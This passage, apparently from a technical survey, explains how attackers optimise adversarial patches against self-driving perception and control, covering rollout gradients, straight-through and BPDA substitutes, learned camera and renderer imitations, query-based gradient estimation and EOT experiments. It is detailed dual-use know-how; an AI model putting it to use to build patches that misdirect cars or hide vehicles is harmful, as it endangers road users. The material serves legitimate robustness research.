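An attacker can handle the feedback in four ways, which differ mainly in how much of the recursion they compute.

| Method | What the attacker computes | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distribution | Direct effect of the patch on recorded frames | A few recordings, made once | Wrong states, and no feedback terms |
| Rollout with states held constant | Direct effect on the frames that the current patch produces | New rollouts as the patch changes | No feedback terms |
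| Differentiation through the rollout | The full recursion | A differentiable simulator and a backward pass through every frame | Exploding or vanishing gradients, and jumps |
| Gradient-free search on rollouts | Outcomes of trial patches | Many rollouts for each improvement | Noise, which grows with the number of parameters |

The lateral-offset example shows how the first two differ. Suppose the attacker blends the patches, with a share $m$ of patch 1 and $1 - m$ of patch 2. At offset $y$, raising $m$ changes the push at a rate of $0.03 - y/3$, which is positive only within 0.09 metres of the lane centre. On recordings from the centre, the gradient is always 0.03, so the attacker moves towards patch 1. If the attacker instead rolls out patch 1 for nine steps and sums the rates at the offsets the car visits, the total is about $-0.18$. The attacker then moves towards patch 2, without differentiating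 through the car's motion. Most of the error in this case came from computing the gradient at the wrong states, not from leaving out the terms for the car's motion.

Some support for this comes from outside adversarial attacks. In *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, List, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to simulate physical systems such as turbulent fluids. They compared training on single steps, on rollouts with no gradient through time, and on rollouts with the full gradient. The full gradient gave the most accurate networks, but rollouts without it came close. The Dirty Road Patch attack from *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) also uses rollouts in this way, with a simple model of the vehicle's motion to predict the views.

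Holding the states constant can still lead to the wrong patch, because an attacker who does this is looking for a stable patch, which may not be optimal. *Performative Prediction* (2020) draws this distinction for predictive models that change the data they are later applied to. A stable choice is the best response to the data it produces, so repeated retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal choice gives the best result once its influence on the data is counted. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, note that stable points can be far from optimal and add the missing influence to the gradient.

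This goes wrong, for example, when the controller overcorrects, so that $y_{next} = -0.5y + e$. A push to the right in the first frame then leaves the car further left a step later, and the offset after two steps is $e_1 - 0.5e_0$. Suppose a change to the patch raises the first push by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.01. The total push rises by 0.02, so an attacker who holds the states constant and maximises the total push accepts the change, even though it lowers the final offset by 0.025.

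### Differentiating through the whole rollout

The full recursion avoids this error, but standard backpropagation then has to keep intermediate values from every frame in memory and pass back through the driving system once per step. In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) tested the full gradient under a time limit in a related attack, which steers other cars so that a simulated self-driving car collides with one of them. They ran 240 searches, each covering 20 seconds of driving in 80 steps, with at most 180 seconds of computing per route. The full gradient found a collision in 75.8% of cases. When they left out every gradient path through the target's driving system and the rendering of its input, the rate rose to 82.5%. The best gradient-free method reached 68.3%.

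The truncated gradient probably did better because each iteration took 1.90 seconds instead of 3.27, which allowed more iterations. This result does not carry over directly to patches. Steering another car changes that car's path, so some gradient remains after truncation, but a patch affects the vehicle only through the vehicle's camera, so the same truncation would make the gradient zero. A patch attacker can drop at most the part of $A_k$ that contains $\partial R/\partial s$, which is the reaction to changed views, and must keep $B_k$.

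Most simulators are also not differentiable, so the attacker usually has to build a substitute. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues attacked a driving policy in a simple racing game with a pattern fixed beside the track (*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, 2021). They trained a neural network to predict the next image from the current image and the action, then optimised the pattern so that the car would reach a chosen view within 25 steps.

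The objective covers the whole rollout, but the algorithm uses the predicted image only to compute the score and takes the next real image from the game. This keeps prediction errors from building up from one image to the next, but it also means that no gradient passes back through the scenery. The steps are still linked through the car's predicted position, which determines where the pattern appears in the image.

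A longer rollout did not always help the attack. With the pattern's strength limited to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, the loss fell from 0.086 at 15 steps to 0.077 at 25, but rose to 0.083 at 30. The researchers attribute the rise to the pattern leaving the camera's view after step 25. In the recursion, $B_k$ is then zero, so the attacker can influence the last steps only through the pattern's earlier effects.

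### When the gradient explodes, vanishes or misses a jump

In the recursion, the effect of the first frame on a later state contains a product of many $A_k$. With patch 2 every factor is 0.8, so the offset at the ninth step contains only 17% of the first push. With patch 1 the factor is $0.8 - 1/3$, or about 0.47, and only 0.2% is left. These gradients vanish because the controller has corrected the early error. But if a patch grew stronger as the car moved away, with $e = 0.01 + 0.5y$, the factor would be 1.3, and a small change in the first push would grow by a factor of about 500,000 over 50 steps. No real car follows such a formula for long, and a gradient that large is little help in deciding which way to change the patch.

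Averaging over random draws does not fix this. Metz and colleagues computed gradients for a simulated walking robot and found that the averaged loss was smooth, but the variance of its gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. The number of rollouts needed for a usable estimate can grow just as fast. A common remedy is to cut the chain of derivatives. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (2024), which is about training driving controllers rather than attacking them, passes no gradient back through the observation or the simulator's state. This brings back the bias of holding states constant. For chaotic systems, List and colleagues derive that this bias grows with the square of the number of steps, while the remaining gradient grows only linearly. A working lane-keeping system is designed to damp errors, so the bias should grow more slowly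 there, unless the patch makes the car unstable.

Jumps, such as a collision or a decision to brake, cause a different failure. The previous section showed that they can make the average of the derivatives zero even though the average score has a slope. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, show that smoothing the jump into a steep ramp may not help in practice. Suppose the derivative is 100 in 1% of rollouts and zero in the rest. Its true average is 1, but 67% of batches of 40 rollouts contain only zeros. Those batches give an estimate of zero with zero measured variance, so the attacker can't detect the error from the variance.

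Gradient-free estimates avoid both problems because they use only the outcomes of rollouts with random noise added. Suh and colleagues prove that these estimates stay unbiased when the simulation has jumps, and that their variance has a bound that grows with the number of steps but not with the size of the derivatives. In a simulated double pendulum, which is chaotic, the gradient-free estimate became less noisy than the gradient-based one as the rollout grew longer.

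The two kinds of estimate can also be combined. If $\hat g_1$ comes from differentiation and $\hat g_0$ from gradient-free sampling, with variances $V_1$ and $V_0$, the least noisy mixture of independent estimates is

$$\hat g = \alpha \hat g_1 + (1 - \alpha)\hat g_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{V_0}{V_0 + V_1}$$

Suh and colleagues add a safeguard that lowers $\alpha$ when the two estimates disagree too much, since a missed jump makes $V_1$ look small. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) doubt that jumps are the main obstacle. They got strong results on standard simulated robot tasks by applying the plain mixture separately at each time step, with no test for jumps. Both groups were optimising controllers. For a patch, whether variance or jumps matter more probably depends on the target, and a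 system that brakes at a threshold looks more like the cases that worried Suh and colleagues.

### What gradient-free search costs

Gradient-free search needs many rollouts, and each one is slow. Yang and colleagues compared their replay method with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next trial. Bayesian optimisation ran 1,000 complete drives per scenario at more than 80 seconds each, which took over 22 hours. The replay method took about four hours, with 74 simulator runs, mostly for calibration, followed by 1,000 gradient steps of 8 seconds each.

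Bayesian optimisation found weaker patterns than the replay method, even though it ran every trial in the true closed loop. Its average deviation was 0.86 with one rectangle (seven parameters) and 0.82 with five (35 parameters). The replay method's average rose from 1.00 to 1.33 with the same change. Unlike the search, the replay method could use the extra parameters, even though its gradient was biased.

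A patch with free pixels has many more parameters. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses a gradient-free method on patches 512 pixels wide, with about 6,000 queries to the driving model for each patch. If each query were instead a full 80-second drive, a single patch would take more than five days without parallel simulation.

### Errors in the vehicle model

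A rollout's accuracy depends on its model of the vehicle. Suppose the attacker assumes that the car keeps 80% of its offset at each step, but the true figure is 75%. With Patch 2, the car's offset then settles at 0.28 m instead of 0.35 m and never reaches the goal. The patch succeeds only if the car keeps more than about 77%, so a small modelling error can make the attack fail. An exact gradient does not prevent this, because it is calculated from the same inaccurate model.

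With EOT, the attacker can handle the uncertain number by sampling a different vehicle response for each rollout, along with the starting position and the light, and optimising the average over all of them. As with views, a wider range generally requires a stronger patch. To pass 0.3 m, a constant push would have to exceed 0.075 at 75% and 0.09 at 70%.

*KING* provides only limited evidence on how much model error an attack can tolerate. Hanselmann and colleagues replaced CARLA's physics with a bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. Its gradients were good enough to find collisions, but the rollouts also used this model to move the cars, so the collision rates do not show how a mismatch between the model and CARLA's physics would affect the attack.

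### Targets with memory

So far the driving system has responded to one frame at a time, but many systems also use earlier frames. The policy that Buddareddygari and colleagues attacked takes the last four images as input. Lane detectors are often recurrent, passing an internal state from each frame to the next. Object trackers link detections over time and typically keep tracking an object through a few frames in which it isn't detected. The recursion still applies if $s_k$ includes the memory as well as the vehicle's position, but the average over frames becomes a poorer surrogate for success.

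Suppose a tracker drops an object after three consecutive misses, and the approach lasts 12 frames. A patch that hides the object in two of every three frames causes eight misses, but the tracker never drops the object. A patch that hides it in four consecutive frames succeeds at the system level, despite having half the component-level success of the first patch.

Outcomes can also differ widely for the same average. If a tracker drops an object after five misses in a row and a patch hides the object in half of 20 frames, the patch always succeeds when the ten misses form one block. If each frame is instead an independent coin toss, a run of five misses occurs only 25% of the time.

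A recurrent network's memory usually fades gradually. As a simple model, let the memory $h$ follow $h_{next} = 0.9h + 0.1z$, where $z$ is 1 in a frame that the patch corrupts and 0 otherwise, and suppose the output changes when $h$ passes 0.6. Nine corrupted frames in a row are enough to change the output. A patch that corrupts every second frame never changes it, however long the approach lasts, because $h$ never rises above 0.53.

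In the lane-centring system that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering angle can differ from its value in the previous camera frame by at most 1.25 degrees. At 45 miles per hour, even a very wrong output in one frame therefore moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives.

An attacker can build the need for consecutive success into the objective. If the target must fail in $r$ frames in a row, a suitable score for a rollout is

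$$\max_{j} \; \min_{j \le k < j + r} F(o_k)$$

This objective takes the weakest frame in each window of $r$ frames and picks the best window. It resembles the worst-case objective of the previous section, but the attacker needs to succeed in only one window and can ignore the rest of the approach. Its gradient comes from a single frame at a time, which makes the search slow and erratic, so a smooth approximation that spreads the weight over several frames is easier to optimise. In a closed loop, the choice of window also depends on the patch, because an early success can steer the car to a position where the patch no longer works in later frames.

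## What to do when part of the system has no usable gradient

Computing the gradient of a rollout requires the derivatives of the renderer, the driving system and the vehicle's motion. In a real machine, at least one of these derivatives is usually missing, and the remedy depends on why it is missing.

The derivative of a discrete step, such as rounding a pixel value, is zero almost everywhere. The same is true when a detector keeps only the most confident of several overlapping boxes for an object, and when a tracker matches that box to an object from earlier frames. A small change to the image changes each box's confidence smoothly, but the choice of box and the match stay the same until they suddenly switch.

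An attacker can use a printer or a camera but has no formula for what it does. A camera's image processor turns raw sensor readings into a picture using a chain of proprietary hardware units. According to *All You Need is RAW* (2021), users do not know how these units behave and cannot differentiate them. Game engines such as Unreal, which renders the images in CARLA, also output frames without derivatives.

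Some controllers choose each action by solving an optimisation problem, such as finding the steering angle that best balances lane position and comfort. The derivative of the solution often exists, but the attacker has to calculate it separately. A model that the attacker can only query probably has a useful gradient too, but the attacker can't compute it without the weights.

### Why sampling alone does not help

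EOT turns jumps in the objective into slopes, but its gradient estimate misses them, as in the earlier example of a random threshold. Suppose a system outputs 1 if $x + t$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, where the attacker controls $x$ and $t$ is uniform on $(-1, 1)$. For $x$ in the same range, the expected output is

$$P(t > -x) = \frac{1 + x}{2}$$

which has slope 1/2, but every sampled derivative is 0, and so is the EOT estimate.

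The attacker can recover the slope by comparing outputs instead of differentiating them. The expected output is $(1 + x + h)/2$ at $x + h$ and $(1 + x - h)/2$ at $x - h$. The difference is $h$, and dividing it by the distance $2h$ between the two inputs gives a slope of 1/2.

The attacker has to estimate both averages from samples. At $x = 0$ with $h = 0.1$ and 40 draws on each side, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of 0.56, more than the slope itself. Using the same 40 values of $t$ on both sides cuts this to 0.24, because most of the randomness cancels. With $h = 0.01$, the standard deviation rises to 0.79 even with shared draws, and 67% of batches show no difference between the two sides. A larger $h$ reduces the noise, but if the average output is curved, it gives the average slope across a wide interval rather than the slope at $x$.

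Onoda and colleagues devised a test for this kind of hidden jump. It compares how much the outputs vary between samples with how much the derivatives vary. In the step example, the outputs vary between 0 and 1 while every derivative is 0, which would not normally happen with a smooth function. When the test indicates a jump, their method ignores the derivatives and uses only the outputs.

### Running the true step forwards and a substitute backwards

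The straight-through estimator keeps the real step but pretends, when computing the gradient, that the step did nothing. If $d$ is the step without a derivative and $f$ is the rest of the system, the attacker computes

$$f\big(x + \mathrm{sg}[d(x) - x]\big)$$

The stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves its contents unchanged in the forward pass but treats them as a constant in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the two copies of $x$ cancel, so $f$ receives exactly $d(x)$. In the backward pass, only the $x$ outside the brackets has a derivative, which is 1. The attacker therefore gets the gradient of $f$ at $d(x)$, without the factor for the derivative of $d$.

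Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They used it to train networks containing units that are either on or off. They called it clearly biased, and noted that the gradient estimate has the right sign for a single layer of such units but not necessarily for several.

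In the step example, the straight-through estimator gives a slope of 1, which has the right sign but is twice the true value. A better substitute is the probability that the output is 1, which is $(1 + x)/2$ and has the right slope. The same idea applies to noisy on/off units, where the cumulative distribution of the noise is a good substitute (*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, 2025). *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives straight-through estimators by approximating both this distribution and the objective as linear, so the straight-through estimate can be inaccurate when the response of later steps is strongly curved between 0 and 1.

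*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied the method to adversarial examples and generalised it to other substitutes under the name BPDA. The attacker runs the true step on the forward pass and uses the gradient of any similar function on the backward pass. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the search often takes more iterations. Using the substitute on both passes, which computes gradients for a system without the true step, was much less effective against one defence and did not work at all against another.

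For images, the plain straight-through estimator needs $d(x)$ to be close to $x$. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* argues that printing and photographing meet this condition well enough. Brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, so the estimated gradient has the right sign, and attacks such as PGD use only the sign. The sign is right if each pixel in the photograph depends on a single printed pixel, but blur mixes neighbouring pixels.

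Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the photograph are each the average of the same two printed pixels. The attacker's score rises by 3 when the left photographed pixel brightens by one unit, and falls by 1 when the right one does. Brightening either printed pixel by one unit brightens both photographed pixels by half a unit, so the score rises by 1. The straight-through estimator ignores the averaging and gives 3 for the left printed pixel and $-1$ for the right, so the attacker darkens the right printed pixel when it should be brightened.

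Misalignment can do more damage. If the signs of the gradient alternate in a chessboard pattern, cropping the photograph one pixel too far to the left reverses all of them. The paper gives imperfect cropping as a possible reason its printed attacks remained weaker than digital ones.

### A simple renderer for the backward pass

For a patch in a three-dimensional scene, $x$ is a flat pattern and $d(x)$ is a whole camera frame, so the two can't be close. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* therefore uses a simple differentiable renderer $r$, which only places the patch in the frame with the right perspective. If $c$ is the game engine, the model's input is

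$$r(x) + \mathrm{sg}[c(x) - r(x)]$$

The forward pass uses the engine's frame, including shadows and weather. In the backward pass, the simple renderer maps the gradient at each frame pixel to the corresponding part of the patch. The renderer's geometry must be accurate, but it can ignore lighting effects such as shadows, because a shadow makes the patch's effect on a pixel smaller without reversing it.

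The method fails if the simple renderer $r$ puts the patch in a slightly different place from the engine. It also goes wrong when a tree covers part of the patch. Because $r$ ignores the tree, gradients from the tree's pixels reach the hidden part of the patch, which can't affect those pixels. An attacker who knows which pixels show the patch can remove these false gradients.

A similar method works for discrete choices, such as matching a box to a track. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies it to simulations where one of several random events happens at each step. The forward pass selects a single event, and the backward pass differentiates a soft version of that choice, which gives every event some weight.

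A temperature parameter sets how soft the soft version is. Suppose two possible matches have scores that differ by 1. With a temperature of 1, the better match gets 73% of the weight, and that weight changes at a rate of 0.20 per unit of score difference. With a temperature of 0.1, the soft version is almost identical to the true choice, but the rate falls to 0.0005. A high temperature therefore gives a usable gradient but makes the substitute less accurate.

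### When the missing step is also random

If the transformation or the step without a usable gradient is random, the attacker can combine BPDA with EOT. The attacker draws $N$ transformations, runs the true step on each result, computes a gradient for each with the substitute, and averages the gradients. Each iteration of the search then takes $N$ runs of the true step. If that step is a game engine, the attacker has to render $N$ new frames. If it is printing, the attacker can photograph one print from $N$ angles, but has to align every photograph with the file.

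*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence against this combination. It passes each image $x$ through a random, non-differentiable function $g$ that makes $g(x)$ very different from $x$ but leaves the classifier's label unchanged. One version compresses the image and then drops and displaces pixels at random.

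This makes the identity a poor substitute, but an attacker who knows the defence may find a better one. Once the random displacements are fixed, moving pixels is a linear map, like the renderer's $Mx + b$, and has an exact derivative. The attacker can then use a rough substitute for the compression alone. A defence's resistance to BPDA with one substitute is therefore weak evidence that it would resist BPDA with others.

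### Learning an imitation of the missing step

A printer or camera is harder to model, because the attacker doesn't know how it changes the image. The attacker can instead add guesses about those changes to $T$. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues sampled random camera noise, changes of lighting and errors in each colour channel. This requires no measurements but, as usual, too wide a range requires a stronger perturbation.

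The alternative is to run the device on many examples and train a differentiable network $\tilde d$ to reproduce its outputs:

$$\min_{\tilde d} \; \sum_i \big\| \tilde d(x_i) - d(x_i) \big\|_1$$

The attacker then differentiates $f(\tilde d(x))$ in the usual way. For colour alone, a very small network is enough. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), researchers printed a chart of 512 colours, photographed it from 50 centimetres and trained a network to predict each photographed colour from the original. Such a network can't reproduce blur, because it treats each colour separately. It is also trained under only one lighting condition, so the attacker still needs EOT to cover others.

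An imitation can match the device's outputs closely and still have a bad gradient. Suppose its output differs from the device's only by a ripple of $0.01 \sin(200x)$. The output is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the slope can be wrong by 2, which is enough to reverse the sign of a true slope of 1.

In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) trained an imitation of a camera's image processor. Its pictures looked like the real ones, but attacks that used its gradients often failed on the real processor. They therefore attacked the imitation with perturbations of random strength, ran the perturbed images through the real processor, and retrained the imitation on the results. This makes the imitation more accurate for the kinds of input that the attack produces. It requires extra runs of the real processor for every image the attacker wants to perturb, and the retrained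 imitation may be no better for other images.

Imitating a game engine is more complicated because shadows, reflections and the camera's position all affect the picture. Earlier attacks on vehicle detectors used differentiable renderers that drew only the vehicle, which the attacker then pasted onto a background. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *DTA* that this gets shadows and reflected light wrong. They instead trained a network on images from CARLA to take a picture of a car in one colour and predict how the car would look in another.

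From each reference picture, the network computes four sets of numbers for every pixel, which it then adds to, subtracts from or multiplies by the new colour. It computes these numbers without using the new colour, which helps to prevent overfitting. The result is close to $Mx + b$, but the network learns the weights from pictures instead of calculating them from the geometry.

Suryanto and colleagues trained the network only on cars that were each a single colour, so that errors in wrapping a pattern around the car could not affect the training. A separate calculation places the pattern on the car according to the camera's position. It treats the car's surface as mostly flat, so the attack randomly varies the assumed camera position to allow for errors.

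With this approach, the attacker can render all the reference pictures in advance. EOT then averages over them, so the search needs no further frames from the engine. But the attack covers only the camera positions and lighting in those pictures, and any errors in the imitation affect both the forward and backward passes. The attacker could correct the forward-pass errors by using the real engine for that pass and the network only for the backward pass, though this would require a new frame for every view.

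Later work combines the two approaches. *CNCA* (2024) uses a standard differentiable renderer for the vehicle's geometry and trains a network to add the light and shadows of the surroundings. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a similar attack that renders a pattern over a whole vehicle and then transfers the vehicle into a photorealistic scene.

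### Choosing an objective before the missing step

Sometimes the attacker can avoid the missing step by optimising something that the system computes before it. To hide a car from a detector, Suryanto and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[-\log\big(1 - \max_b C_b(t(x'))\big)\big]$$

where $C_b$ is the detector's confidence that box $b$ contains a car. This surrogate objective ignores the threshold and the discarding of duplicates. If no box has high confidence, nothing can pass the threshold, so it doesn't matter which duplicates the detector would discard. The Dirty Road Patch attack similarly optimises the bend in the predicted lane instead of the car's final position.

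A surrogate needs only the usual $N$ passes through the model for each EOT update, and no runs of the step it replaces. It works if improving the surrogate's value brings the attacker closer to the real goal, which is not always the case. Suppose a detector reports a car when its confidence is above 0.5, and the attacker compares two patches over two equally likely views.

| | Confidence in view 1 | Confidence in view 2 | Average loss | Views in which the car is hidden |
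|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 | None |
| Patch B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.55 | View 2 |

An attacker who minimises the loss chooses patch A, although it never hides the car. Patch B has a higher loss because the logarithm heavily penalises the detector's confidence of 0.95 in view 1, where patch B fails anyway. An attacker could reduce this problem with a loss that levels off at confidences well above the threshold, but such a loss has little gradient in views where the attack is far from succeeding.

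The maximum causes a smaller problem because it passes a gradient only to the most confident box. Lowering that box's confidence can leave another box almost as confident as the first one was, so the search then has to deal with the boxes one at a time.

### Differentiating a controller that optimises

For a controller that solves an optimisation problem, the attacker may be able to calculate the exact derivative. Let $J(a, o)$ be the controller's cost for taking action $a$ given the observation $o$, and let $a^*$ be the action with the lowest cost. The slope of the cost with respect to $a$ is zero at that point, and it must stay zero when $o$ changes slightly. For a single action and a single observation, this gives

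$$\frac{d a^*}{d o} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial a^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial a\, \partial o}$$

For example, suppose the cost is $(a - o)^2 + a^2$, which penalises both missing the target $o$ and steering hard. The best action is $o/2$, and the formula gives its derivative correctly as $-(4)^{-1} \times (-2) = 1/2$. The attacker does not need to differentiate through the steps the controller took to find that action.

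This is a form of sensitivity analysis. Suh and colleagues mention it as a way to differentiate simulators that solve an optimisation problem at every time step, but warn that jumps caused by geometry can remain. Controllers can have jumps too. If passing an obstacle on the left is almost as good as passing it on the right, a small change in the observation can switch the best action from one to the other, and you can't detect the switch from the derivative on either side. The derivative is also zero while the steering is at its limit.

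### Estimating the gradient from outputs

An attacker who can only query the system can apply the finite-difference idea to many pixels at once. Let $F(x)$ be the attacker's score, and let $u$ be a random direction with an independent standard normal value for each pixel. Adding the noise $\sigma u$ to $x$ and averaging gives a smoothed score, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_u[F(x + \sigma u)] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_u[F(x + \sigma u)\, u]$$

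The right-hand side contains no derivative of $F$. Changing $x$ shifts the bell curve from which the attacker draws trial inputs, so the derivative applies to the known formula for that curve. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, test each direction both forwards and backwards:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

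The estimate moves toward $u_i$ if the score rises in that direction and away from it if the score falls. Like the gradient-free estimates for rollouts, it stays unbiased if $F$ has jumps, but only for the smoothed score, which may differ from $F$ when $\sigma$ is large.

Using pairs matters because single-query estimates can be very noisy. For example, if $F$ is 1 everywhere and $\sigma$ is 0.01, a single query gives an estimate of $100u$, which is pure noise, whereas the two halves of a pair cancel exactly. *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?* (2025) also identifies high variance as a weakness of single-query estimates.

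For the same reason, both queries in a pair should use the same transformation when the attacker adds EOT. If the score differs by 0.5 between two views and each query uses a different view, dividing by $2\sigma$ turns that difference into an error of $25u$. An attacker with a simulator can reuse the random seed, but one with a real camera can't reproduce the light and sensor noise exactly.

### Why the noise grows with dimension

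Each pair measures the slope in only one of $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of values that the attacker controls. If $F$ is close to linear near $x$, with gradient $g$, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{d + 1}{n}\, \|g\|^2$$

The error is therefore about as large as the gradient itself until the attacker has tested roughly $d$ directions. For a colour image 299 pixels square, $d$ is 268,203. According to *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching* (2025), even the lowest achievable variance for this kind of random finite difference grows linearly with $d$. Changing one value at a time gives a nearly exact gradient but takes $d + 1$ queries.

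Attackers can often manage with far fewer because they only need a direction that improves the score. With 50 pairs on an image of that size, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is only about 0.014, but many small improvements add up. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) needed a median of 11,550 queries per image when they could see the classifier's probabilities.

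The attacker can also reduce $d$ by searching in a subspace, as Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Position*. The attacker draws a short random vector $u$ with $r$ values and expands it to the full size with a fixed matrix $P$. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the average estimate is $PP^\top g$, the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace. The noise then grows with $r$ instead of $d$.

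For a patch, $P$ can enlarge a coarse pattern. In *GRAPHITE*, Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) search for patterns at low resolution and can enlarge them afterwards. Going from 244 by 244 pixels to 32 by 32 reduces the number of values from 178,608 to 3,072. The search can't find finer detail, but a camera might blur that detail away anyway.

If only one step lacks a gradient, the attacker can estimate the gradient of that step alone. Suppose a white-box lane detector passes ten numbers to a controller that the attacker can only run. The attacker can estimate the controller's derivative with respect to all ten by changing each number up and down, which takes 20 runs, and then backpropagate the result through the detector to the patch. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but each change must be large enough to cross any jumps in the controller's output.

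### Averaging over views without multiplying the queries

Testing $n$ directions in each of $N$ views takes $2nN$ queries per search step, or 4,000 for 50 directions and 40 views. Liu and colleagues give the variance of the resulting gradient estimate as proportional to $d/(nN)$, which holds if every view gets its own directions. Extra views then reduce the noise as much as extra directions do. If all views share the same $n$ directions, extra views reduce only the noise from sampling views, and the error from testing too few directions remains.

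The attacker should therefore test each new direction in a new view. Suppose the pattern has many pixels and its gradient varies between views as much as in the earlier two-view example. For a fixed number of queries, using random views makes the variance of the gradient estimate about 40% higher than using a single view that has the average gradient. Testing every direction in 40 views makes the variance about 40 times as high as in that single-view case, because the same number of queries tests only a fortieth as many directions.

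EOT can still require many more queries because the example must remain adversarial across transformations, which is harder. Ilyas and colleagues' 2017 attack took a mean of 24,780 queries without transformations and 3.78 million with random rotations of up to 30 degrees. The comparison is rough because the second figure comes from only ten images, with a perturbation limit twice as large and a requirement of more than 90% success across rotations.

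### Searching with only the final decision

The hardest case is a system that reveals only its decision, such as a label, because even a finite difference is usually zero. Ilyas and colleagues' 2018 paper turns labels into a score by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging how highly the target label ranks. As in the step example, averaging over noise provides a usable gradient, but here the attacker adds the noise that plays the role of $t$. The attacker then estimates the gradient of that average. Each gradient estimate requires many scores, each computed from many queries, which raised the median from 11,550 queries to 2.7 million.

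EOT already averages over random transformations, so it can provide the smoothing without any added noise. Feng and colleagues directly maximise the share of views in which the attack succeeds:

$$S(x') = P_{t \sim T}\big(\text{the label of } t(x') \text{ is } y_t\big)$$

An attacker can estimate the gradient of the component-level success rate $S$ from differences such as $[S(x' + \beta u) - S(x')]\,u/\beta$, where $u$ is the direction of the trial change and $\beta$ is its size. This needs no surrogate, because the differences use $S$ directly.

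Adding EOT to an older decision-only attack works less well. That attack looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, so Feng and colleagues had to count an image as successful only if the target label appeared in at least 80% of views. The attack therefore treats images that succeed in 10% and 70% of views the same, even though the difference is useful. It took about 2 million queries on average, compared with 5,500 for maximising $S$ directly, although maximising $S$ altered nearly the whole image.

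Maximising $S$ fails where $S$ is flat. If the attack works in none of the sampled views, or in all of them, and small changes don't alter that, every gradient estimate is zero. Feng and colleagues therefore start with a picture of the target object laid over the original, which already succeeds in many views, and remove parts of it while keeping the success rate above a minimum. They then adjust the remaining colours to raise $S$. This method also limits the search, because the starting picture influences the final pattern.

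Often only a few parameters lack a gradient. For example, a patch's colours usually have one, but its position in whole pixels does not. In *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter (2023) draw candidates from a probability distribution and improve each one with gradient steps on the parameters that have gradients. They then shift the distribution towards the best candidates and repeat. A search without gradients has to cover a space that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so using gradients for the thousands of colour values makes the search much more practical.

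## Experiments with still images, renderings and printed objects

In the first large test of EOT, Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the same classifier used in the printed-photograph experiments of 2016. They started with flat images, then moved on to rendered 3D models and finally two 3D-printed objects. The percentages they reported, like other early ones, are now mainly of historical interest, but later experiments still follow much the same design.

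Each image or object had a randomly chosen wrong label as its target, and the experiments measured the share of views in which the classifier gave that label. The range of each transformation was set by hand, and values were drawn from it at random. Brightness, colour and noise are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Transformation | Flat images | Rendered models | Printed objects |
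|---|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | Any | Any |
| Shift | Anywhere in the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | – | Solid colour | Solid colour |
| Added brightness | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Multiplied brightness | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Colour error in each channel | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 added, 0.7 to 1.3 multiplied |
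| Pixel noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

Athalye and colleagues tested flat images using the first 1,000 in ImageNet's validation set, so they did not select easy ones. They made one adversarial example from each image and tested it under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of views and a correct label in 0.9%. The success rate had a standard deviation of only 4.4 points between images, so few examples did badly. Without an attack, the classifier labelled the transformed images correctly in only 70.0% of views, but it gave the target label in just 0.01%, so the transformations alone can't explain the attack's success.

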